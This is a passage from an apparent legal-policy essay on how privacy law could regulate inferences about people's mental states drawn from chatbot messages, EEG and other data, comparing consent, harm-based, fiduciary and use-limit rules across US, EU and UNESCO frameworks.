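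Setting a minimum probability does not solve the problem, because clues add up. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are depressed, and depressed users are twice as likely as others to mention each of four things: poor sleep, a cancelled dinner, a skipped meal and a day off work. If the remarks are otherwise unrelated, a user's estimated chance of depression rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and finally 64% as they mention each one. No single remark reaches a threshold of 50%, but the four together pass it, so none of them can be singled out as the sensitive one.

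The federal MIND Act's category of "other related data" would raise this difficulty if Congress ever attached duties to it, because the category is wide enough to include nearly every recording of a person talking.

Colorado's rule reduces this difficulty by attaching the duty to the inference instead of the underlying data. *Privacy by proxy*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from phone location data showing visits to a mosque. The company can recognise when it has made that inference much more easily than it can predict everything its data might one day reveal. Solove, in *Personal and Sensitive Data*, cites Washington's My Health My Data Act as another law that recognises inferences, though he still considers the category of sensitive data "unworkable".

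His criticism still has some force. Legislators who regulate conclusions must list which ones count, and a list that includes depression but not low mood will produce disputes over borderline cases. A company may also never draw a conclusion in a form a regulator would recognise. An advertising system might learn that people who write at four in the morning often click on advertisements for sleeping pills, and show them more, and a rule about labels would not apply because the system never labelled anyone as depressed or sleepless.

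Solove would regulate according to harm and risk instead of the nature of the data. This could cover the advertising system, but a regulator would have to show what harm an advertisement for sleeping pills had done to a particular group of users. With a list of forbidden conclusions, a company at least knows in advance what it may not do, even if the list's boundaries are arbitrary.

Consent raises a separate problem. Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that people cannot anticipate which of their data needs protecting, because machine learning can draw conclusions from data that seems irrelevant. The inference may also be about someone who has no dealings with the company. If the woman tells her chatbot that her sister has stopped eating and no longer answers the phone, the company could infer that the sister is depressed. The sister has not consented,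 and the company may have no way to contact her. A consent rule would in practice forbid the company to keep that inference, which seems the right result, but a rule that relied on people objecting would not protect her.

Solove's dilemma is therefore a decisive objection to treating all text, voice and video as sensitive because of what they might reveal, but not to rules about particular inferences. Solove himself does not oppose wider protection, since he thinks protecting neural data is not enough.

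### Is an inference speech?

Businesses in the United States have argued that the First Amendment protects their use of data as well as their speech. Their best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck down a Vermont law by six votes to three.

American pharmacies keep records of which doctor prescribed which drug. Companies called data miners bought and analysed these records, and drug manufacturers used the results to decide which doctors their sales representatives should visit and what to tell them. Unless the doctor consented, Vermont's law barred pharmacies from selling or disclosing the records for marketing and barred manufacturers from using them for that purpose. The state legislature complained that the data let salespeople tailor their pitch to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes", so the case was partly about using behavioural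 records to influence people according to what they seemed to think.

The Court held that the law targeted speech with a particular content, marketing, and particular speakers, the drug manufacturers. Academic organisations could still buy the data, even to argue against the manufacturers. Vermont's law failed the heightened scrutiny that such laws receive. *NetChoice v. Bonta*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, explains that under this test the state must show that its goals matter and that it chose an appropriate way of pursuing them.

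The Court wrote in the opinion that it had previously held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", which could affect any law on inferences. A label such as "low mood" is newly created information. A chatbot company could argue that a state ban on inferring depression stops it from creating information, and that the ban is based on content because it covers depression but not musical taste.

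The argument has weaknesses. The Court said there was a "strong argument" that the prescription records were speech, but it did not decide the point because Vermont would have lost even if the records were just a commodity. It also accepted that governments may regulate conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. A ban on hiring by race, for example, can require an employer to take down a sign that says "White Applicants Only". A state could similarly argue that it is regulating how companies treat people, and that a score no human reads expresses nothing to anyone.

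Lawyers disagree about how far *Sorrell* reaches. Bhagwat's paper *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012) observes that the Court avoided the fundamental question of whether a flat restriction on disclosing data abridges free speech. Solove expects the ruling to have little effect on privacy law because the Court objected mainly to Vermont singling out drug marketing. EPIC's brief in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), which defends a New Jersey privacy law, argues that *Sorrell* covers only restrictions that favour one viewpoint over another, and that courts apply at most intermediate scrutiny to limits on commercial disclosure of personal data. That standard requires a substantial state interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

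The closest ruling on creating information about people came from an Illinois state court. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), a company that made face-recognition templates from online photographs argued that the First Amendment protected its analysis. The judge accepted that the amendment applied but refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Illinois's consent rule was likely to survive intermediate scrutiny. The ruling binds no other court, but it suggests that a state may require consent before a company extracts new information from material it already has.

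Under *Sorrell*, some rules about mental states are safer than others. AB 1883 looks relatively secure because it regulates how employers treat their staff. A rule requiring consent before any company stores an inference about mental health would face a serious challenge but could probably be defended, at least if courts follow the approach in the Clearview case. The riskiest would be a law that banned only the use of inferred moods to choose advertisements, while letting companies sell the same inferences to insurers or researchers, because the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law for singling out marketing in a similar way.

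This is in tension with the answer to the overbreadth objection, which was to regulate only certain uses. The Court hinted at how to satisfy both demands in a passage that EPIC quotes, where it wrote that a law allowing sale or disclosure only in "a few narrow and well-justified circumstances" would be "quite a different case". A state could therefore generally forbid companies to keep or use inferences about mental states, but permit uses that serve the person or protect her safety. Such a law would not single out advertisers or any particular message.

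Duties to write reports can also raise free speech problems. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) concludes that every impact assessment requirement is now open to challenge, because the court said that forcing a business to disclose even purely commercial information triggers First Amendment scrutiny. It adds, however, that assessments under general state privacy laws focus more on how companies collect and use data. An assessment of whether a mood score is accurate and necessary does not require the company to judge anyone's speech, so it should be easier to defend.

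First Amendment objections can also be raised against brain data laws. Yaeger, in *To Use Your Brain, First Accept the Terms and Conditions*, sees potential First Amendment barriers to a Minnesota bill on neural data. The First Amendment restrains only American governments, so it gives Europe and Chile no reason to leave inferences unregulated.

### Laws that already require inferences

Some inferences about the mind save lives, and legislators have begun to require them. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law's definition of emotion recognition includes software that interprets emotional signals in text. The European Commission excludes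 such software from the AI Act's ban.

California's SB 243 similarly requires operators to refer such users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts, which they must measure with evidence-based methods. A ban on inferring emotional states from messages would forbid much of what both states require. Requiring consent for these inferences would fail people who most need help, since someone planning suicide may refuse to give it.

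Two features of these laws reduce the conflict. Both refer to thoughts that users express, so an operator can do much of what they require by responding to what users write. The line between expressed and inferred thoughts is blurred, because a user who says goodbye to everyone and gives away her dog has expressed something without stating it. But neither law plainly requires companies to search months of cheerful conversation for signs of hidden despair. California also bars operators from including personal information in their annual reports, so the state learns the number of referrals but not who received them.

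A broader rule could therefore include an exception for detecting danger, if the company used the result only to help. One model is Colorado's exception for obvious purposes, which requires deletion within 24 hours, though a company might need to keep records longer to see that a user is getting worse. Without such a limit, an operator that must look for suicidal thoughts will have a list of people who had them, which is the kind of record privacy advocates fear, and neither law on companion chatbots clearly stops it from using that list for something else.

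Safety exceptions need their own limits, as the dispute over the one in AB 1883 shows. People may also confide less in a chatbot that they know monitors them for signs of danger, particularly if a false alarm could send police to their home.

Rules protecting children also push companies to infer users' ages. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, the law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, requires online businesses to estimate the age of child users with reasonable certainty or give every user the protections meant for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricts algorithmic feeds for minors, so platforms have to work out which users are adults. Companies can do this from behaviour, as OpenAI does when it estimates whether an account belongs to a minor.

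Age is not a mental state, so a rule about inferred beliefs, emotions and intentions would not cover systems that estimate age. The two would conflict only if legislators restricted the analysis of messages itself, because a company may estimate both age and mood from the same conversation.

### If the guess is wrong, has anyone lost privacy?

One objection is that privacy law should not cover false inferences. A company that wrongly labels a cheerful woman as depressed has learned nothing true about her mind. On this view, the company has misjudged her, as a shop would if it confused her with another customer, and the remedy would be to correct the error or require better software. Because emotion recognition is so unreliable, privacy law would not cover a large share of the cases that worry people if the objection is right.

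One answer is that the same system can both expose private facts and misjudge people. The best model in Sehgal and colleagues' study of ChatGPT histories was right about 34% of the people it flagged as depressed. A company that used it to flag 100 users would discover something private about roughly 34 of them and misjudge the rest. It would treat them all alike because it would not know which were which. A rule that applied only to accurate inferences would be impossible to follow, because no organisation can ever be completely certain that an inference is true, as Holder (2020) points out in *The Legal Status of Inferences*.

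A person may also have to give up privacy to correct a false inference. An insurer might go on classing the woman as depressed unless she hands over medical records or explains why she writes at four in the morning.

Uncertain inferences can expose people too. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* points out that a stalker does not need a victim's current address if a system can work out where she probably is. The victim has disclosed nothing new, and the guess can endanger her without being right every time. A controlling partner who learned from an app that a woman was probably planning to leave would be dangerous for the same reason, and might be just as dangerous if the app was wrong.

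American courts have been less receptive to claims of harm from false inferences. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and wrongly marked thousands of them as potential matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people sue in federal court because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It ruled that 6,332 others, whose misleading files had stayed inside the company, had suffered no concrete harm and could not sue there. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) argues that the requirement of concrete harm suits inferred information badly, because such information can affect what happens to someone without any clear moment of injury.

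If a chatbot company secretly labelled a user as depressed and never shared the label, she probably could not sue for damages in federal court. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that 6,332 people with misleading alerts in their credit files had no standing to seek damages for those alerts, because the files had not been sent to third parties. Regulators do not have to show that a particular person was injured, so for internal labels a legislature would do better to rely on regulators than on private lawsuits alone.

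The distinction between intrusion and misjudgment still matters for the choice of remedy. Rights to correct an inference and duties to test software for errors help people whom a company has misjudged, but not those it has judged accurately. Legislators who justify a ban only by citing bad science will lose that justification if the science improves. The preamble to the EU's AI Act avoids this problem by also citing the power that employers and schools hold over the people they monitor, which would be just as great if the software were always right.

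## What would a broader rule look like?

A broader rule could protect more kinds of data, restrict what companies do with their conclusions about people's minds, or require companies to act in their users' interests. Restrictions on use work best in everyday cases. They could let a chatbot detect that the woman is upset and reply gently, while stopping the company behind it from selling that conclusion or using it to time an advertisement. Protecting more kinds of data works less well, because a rule limited to bodily signals would leave out her typed messages, and extending it to those messages would cover almost everything anyone writes.

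### Cognitive biometric data

Magee and colleagues make the most developed proposal for a wider category. They define cognitive biometric data as neural data, as well as other biometric or biosensor data that could be processed to infer a person's mental states. Legislators would add this category to the sensitive data in an existing privacy act, as several states have done with neural data. A company whose virtual reality headset recorded both EEG and pupil size would need opt-in consent for both, whereas Montana's law protects only the EEG.

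Magee and colleagues propose a minimum standard for places without a privacy act: opt-in consent, collection only for specified purposes, rights to see, correct and delete the data, and good security. Their proposal is stricter about anonymous data than most privacy laws, which usually let companies do what they like with recordings once they have removed the names or pooled the results. Magee and colleagues would keep the protections in place, because someone might identify the people again or still infer their mental states. They also want companies to process raw recordings on the person's own device by default, or else encrypt them so that only that person and anyone they authorise can read them.

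Processing data on the device protects the recording more than it protects what is inferred from it. The headband's app could calculate "low mood" on the woman's phone and send only those two words to the company. Magee and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on consent to prevent it, but they also suggest that a company might reduce the data it collects by taking only the inferences, not the recordings. This has a benefit, because researchers have linked EEG recordings to unrelated matters such as drug use, which nobody can extract from a two-word label. But the label may be what the woman most wants to keep private.

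Cognitive biometric data almost certainly does not include plain text. Magee and colleagues mention social media interactions among the seemingly harmless sources that can reveal mental states, but their definition requires data from a biometric source or a biosensor. The rhythm of the woman's typing would probably count, but the words she typed would not, as under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act.

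Magee and colleagues deliberately limit their category to data with a biometric origin, which they think gives legislators "a clearer and more actionable legal standard". Ienca's earlier work with Malgieri used the wider term "mental data", which includes diaries. But Magee and colleagues also say that the law should treat data alike when it allows similar inferences and poses similar risks. By that principle, a diary belongs in the category at least as much as a pulse reading does.

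The boundary is also unclear because it depends on what someone could infer. Almost any film of a face could reveal a mood, so a family's holiday videos might qualify if a company stored them. Victory described the same difficulty in defining neural data. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification have similar ambiguities, and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful cases. The comparison only partly works, because engineers can test whether a scan identifies someone, whereas nearly every recording of a living body reveals something about how alert or agitated the person is. Guidance could exclude step counts today, but regulators would have to revisit it whenever models improved.

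### UNESCO's wider definition

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Its first draft, written in 2024 by an expert group that included Farahany and Ienca, used the term "cognitive biometric data". The adopted text goes further and, according to UNESCO, covers both neural data and "non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states", such as eye movements, heart rate variability and the skin's electrical conductivity.

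That is nearly the reverse of California's definition, which excludes anything a company infers from nonneural information. Read literally, UNESCO's wording covers the woman's messages, because it doesn't mention a sensor. But its three examples are all bodily signals, as are the MIND Act's examples of "other related data". The Recommendation is also about neurotechnology, so a government could follow it conscientiously without considering chatbots.

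Some of the specific limits are narrower than the definition. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, governments should prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, which choose what people see online. They should also restrict its use for "nudging", which means steering people's choices by how the options are presented, and prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. If governments copied those limits unchanged, a company would break them by using EEG to time advertisements, but might not if it used chat messages to time the same advertisements.

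According to ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of neurotechnology*, the Recommendation also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or profile them, and advises against its non-therapeutic use by children.

The Recommendation is not binding, and UN News (2025) describes it as guidance on which governments can base national policies. According to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026), its value lies in setting a shared baseline and encouraging countries to reform their own laws. The paper also criticizes the Recommendation for relying heavily on informed consent, because people may not understand or control the probabilistic conclusions that software draws about them. This weakness would remain even if a country made the text binding.

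The World Economic Forum (2025) states the same idea without tying it to neurotechnology. It wants regulators to protect people from inferences about their mental and health states "regardless of the data source", where these could undermine their rights, dignity or opportunities. The last condition keeps the principle from applying to every chatbot reply, but it makes the test one of harm, because a regulator has to decide which inferences threaten someone's opportunities.

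Other international bodies have focused more on neurotechnology itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 that ask governments and companies to safeguard brain data and other information gained through neurotechnology. They do not cover a mood inferred from a diary, so they do not help the woman with the chatbot.

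### Europe's ethics group on neuro-AI

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks that rules about data are too narrow. Its September 2026 statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, interfaces and business practices that together turn brain signals into products.

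The group's main reason is that these systems work in a loop. They infer a person's mental state, act on the person, measure the response and adjust. Products of this kind are already on sale. In February 2026 NextSense launched earbuds that read EEG and play sounds intended to deepen the wearer's sleep, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A privacy rule would govern who could see the recordings, but it would do little to ensure that the sounds were good for the sleeper or to stop the company from tuning them to make her depend on the earbuds.

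A chatbot that reads a user's mood, replies and reads her reaction forms the same kind of loop. The ethics group compares the potential of neuro-AI to that of language models, which it says draw on and shape their users' thoughts, emotions and preferences. But it defines neuro-AI systems as those that combine AI with neurotechnology, which excludes ordinary chatbots even though the group's argument applies to them.

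The chief weakness of governing infrastructures is that regulators have to apply rules to particular companies. The group calls for a systemic response across many areas of regulation, proportionate to present and plausible future capabilities. Legislators would have to turn that into specific duties before regulators could enforce them against a company.

### Rules about harm and use

Solove proposes that the law stop sorting data into types. In the article on which his recent essays build, he argues that looking at data alone tells regulators nothing useful, and that legal protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data. In his October 2026 essay on privacy of the mind, he applies the same thinking to neural data. He criticises states that leave out the peripheral nervous system, and calls for rethinking how the law regulates personal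 data in general.

The harm from inferring a mental state depends on how the inference is used. Suppose a company flagged 1,000 users as depressed with the best model from the study of ChatGPT histories, which would be right about 340 of them. If the company gave all 1,000 gentler replies, the 660 it had misjudged would receive slightly odd messages. If an insurer raised premiums for the same 1,000, it would charge 660 people for a condition they did not have and 340 for one they had never disclosed. The data and the error rate are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the data could not distinguish them.

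José Muñoz, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a similar case on behalf of scientists in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). US states define neural data differently, which complicates work for laboratories that collect and share recordings. A university that pools EEG recordings to study epilepsy and a company that sells them to an insurer may hold identical files, and a definition based on source puts both under the same rules. Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Chilean case against Emotiv. As he describes it, Girardi objected largely to how the company used recordings, since it kept them in its cloud even after a user deleted their account, and its policy allowed it to share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved.

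The United States already has a law of this kind for genetics, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, and largely bars them from asking for it. Magee and colleagues praise the act because it lets people share their genetic data without fear of misuse. That is a reason to copy its method as well as its aim, because it restricts what powerful organisations may do and doesn't depend on patients reading privacy notices.

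The chief weakness of a harm-based rule is that many harms from inferred moods are small and cumulative, so they are hard for a regulator to show. One advertisement for comfort food on a bad evening does almost nothing to the woman who sees it. Two hundred, each arriving when she is least able to resist, might matter a good deal, but no single one would look worth investigating. The right to reasonable inferences that scholars have proposed in Europe is just as debatable.

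The use of data can also change after a company collects it. People wrote to Character.AI's chatbots, and a bankruptcy court is now deciding whether an investor may buy their conversations. A regulator who had judged only the original use would have missed the main risk. Solove's version can address this risk because it counts the risks of collecting and transferring data, but only if the regulator considers bankruptcy while the company is still solvent.

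### Duties of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, who owe special duties to the people they serve partly because those people cannot easily check their work. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a fiduciary relationship forms when one party acts for another, has discretion over something important that belongs to that person, and is hard for that person to monitor. A company that holds a year of someone's confessions fits this description fairly well.

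Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users duties of confidentiality, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty would forbid them to manipulate users or to design systems that create conflicts of interest, which in Balkin's view include systems that promote addictive behaviour. The company would have to act in the woman's interest whatever its terms said, whereas today's rules expect her to read the terms and decide whether to accept them.

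A duty of loyalty attaches to the relationship, so nobody has to decide whether a message is biometric, neural or sensitive. It also covers the advertising system that learned to show sleeping pills to people who write at four in the morning, which a rule about inferences might miss. The duty would apply if the company had used what it knew about the woman against her interests, whatever form that knowledge took.

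Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers expect some people to argue that neurotechnology companies already owe such duties under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. They point to the findings in Colorado's neural data act, which say that collecting neural data involves involuntary disclosure, and that people who agree to a limited use may not know how much they are revealing. The European Union's Data Governance Act also borrows the idea. It requires intermediaries that help people share their data to act in those people's best interests, but that does not extend to a chatbot company.

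Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the best-known criticism of the model in 2019, arguing that it creates irreconcilable conflicts between a company's duties to its users and its duties to its shareholders. A company that sells advertising earns more when it knows more about people and keeps them online for longer. If its directors gave up that revenue for the users' sake, shareholders would lose money.

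A legislature could resolve the legal part of this conflict by giving priority to the duty to users. Directors must obey the law even when it costs money, and shareholders cannot insist that a carmaker fit cheaper brakes than the safety rules allow. The commercial part is harder, because if loyalty forbids a company to profit from its users' weak moments, it forbids some of the most lucrative advertising on the internet. To avoid that result, judges might interpret loyalty so narrowly that it would change little. Other critics argue that the principle is too vague to implement.

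Software with a duty of loyalty would also need to infer more about people's minds. Benthall and Shekman, whose work Davis Wright Tremaine describes, propose that an AI system in a fiduciary role should identify whom it serves, assess their best interests and behave accordingly. To assess the woman's best interests, the system would need some idea of what she wants and how she is feeling. A duty of loyalty therefore protects her against the company misusing what it knows about her, but not against the company knowing it.

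### Using an inference without keeping or selling it

The last design allows a company to infer a mental state in order to help the person, and forbids most other uses. IAPP's *Mind matters* reports that many privacy experts want to move in this direction, from notices and choices towards clear rules about what businesses can and cannot do with sensitive data. In statutory form, such a rule might have four parts:

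1. A company may infer a person's beliefs, emotions or intentions to provide a service that she asked for.
2. It may keep the inference only while that service needs it, and must show it to her on request.
3. It may not sell or disclose the inference, or use it to choose advertisements, set prices, or make decisions about her credit, insurance or work.
4. It may act on signs that someone is in danger, and may use any record of them only to help that person.

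The rule applies to typed messages, faces and EEG. The second part lets a companion chatbot ask a user who was sad yesterday how they are feeling. The third part has to mention advertising separately because a ban on selling data would still allow most of it. Magee and colleagues found in a 2024 review of privacy policies that Meta, Microsoft and the fitness company WHOOP all said they did not sell personal data but reserved the right to use it to target advertisements.

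Much depends on the phrase "a service that she asked for", since a company could try to include personalised offers in that service. Legislators could instead refer to what an ordinary customer would expect, as California does for neural data, though companies would then try to change what customers expect.

Deleting the label also achieves little if the company keeps the messages, because it can later run them through a language model and recreate "low mood" in seconds. The rule would therefore have to forbid the company from analysing old messages for a prohibited purpose, which is harder to police than a ban on storing labels.

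Regulators could partly get around the secrecy by testing the system's output. An auditor might open 1,000 pairs of test accounts. Both accounts in a pair would ask about the same subjects, but one would write as someone in a low mood. If 9% of the low-mood accounts saw advertisements for comfort food and 3% of the others did, the system would be responding to mood, whether or not anyone had programmed it to. The subjects must match because someone who asks how to treat insomnia might see an advertisement for sleeping pills whatever her mood. These tests would catch a pattern across many users, but they couldn't show that the company had used a particular person's mood on a particular evening.

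### Five cases

Five uses of AI show how the designs differ. A car beeps when its camera detects that the driver's eyelids are closing. A chatbot checks typed messages for signs of suicidal intent and offers a helpline number. A chatbot company infers from a user's typed messages that she is feeling low and shows her an advertisement that evening. A tutoring program infers from a pupil's typed answers that he is confused and explains the problem another way. An employer uses a language model to score its staff's mood from their messages.

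The table assumes that a legislature has made each design binding. In the first two columns, the law requires opt-in consent for any data the definition covers.

| Case | Cognitive biometric data | UNESCO's definition, read literally | Harm and risk | Loyalty | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver fatigue camera | Consent needed | Consent needed | Light rules if it only beeps | Allowed, but the carmaker may not use the data against the driver | Allowed |
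| Suicide-risk check | Not covered | Consent needed | Allowed, with precautions against false alarms | Allowed, and perhaps required by the duty of care | Allowed, with limits on records |
| Advert timed to low mood | Not covered | Consent needed | Restricted if a regulator can show harm or risk | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tutor that notices confusion | Not covered | Consent needed | Light rules | Allowed | Allowed |
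| Employer scoring the mood of messages | Not covered | Consent needed, though workers can hardly refuse | Strict rules, since pay and jobs are at stake | Probably not covered | Forbidden, if the law covers employers |

The category of cognitive biometric data covers only the fatigue camera, the least troubling of the five examples, though it would also cover versions of the others that used a camera or microphone. The carmaker could not avoid the rule by arguing that drowsiness is a physical state, because the definition depends on what else someone could infer from the same eye movements. But consent would be a poor rule for a safety device, since a tired driver should not be able to refuse the warning.

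Read literally, UNESCO's definition covers all five cases and does not distinguish between them. The tutor would need the pupil's consent before noticing that he was lost, and a company could get the woman's consent to the advertisement along with her agreement to everything else.

Rules about harm sensibly treat the employer as the most serious case and the tutor as one of the least serious, but it is unclear how they would treat the advertisement. A duty of loyalty handles the advertisement better, but it probably would not cover the employer, which does not act on the workers' behalf when it monitors them, or the software supplier, which serves the employer. A separate workplace ban like California's AB 1883 would fill that gap whichever rule applied to consumer products.

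The limits on use give a definite answer in every row if legislators apply them to employers. The worker did not ask for the mood score, so the first part of the rule does not permit it. The answer would be the same if the employer used headbands. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people will be most productive and when they should take a break. A worker might welcome that forecast on her own phone, and the rule would let her have it while keeping it from her manager.

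### Who might write a model law

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often cite, is working with the European Law Institute on principles for biometric technology that legislators could copy. The European Law Institute's *ALI-ELI Project on Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* says the principles will help to determine when people should be allowed to use such technology and process the related data. The project is also concerned with how far anyone can validly draw inferences from biometric data, so it may deal directly with emotion recognition. Ienca is one of its advisers.

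The European Law Institute still describes the principles as forthcoming. They would not bind any legislature. Because they concern data from the human body or its functions, they will probably offer little guidance on typed messages.

The Uniform Law Commission's work on mental privacy appears to be at an earlier stage. Farahany's committee is a study committee, which advises the commission on whether to draft a law. A drafting committee would then have to write one, the commission would have to approve it, and each state would decide whether to pass it. A uniform act could at least settle whether a muscle-reading wristband produces neural data, which now depends on the state. An act based on Farahany's category of cognitive biometric data would cover the wristband.
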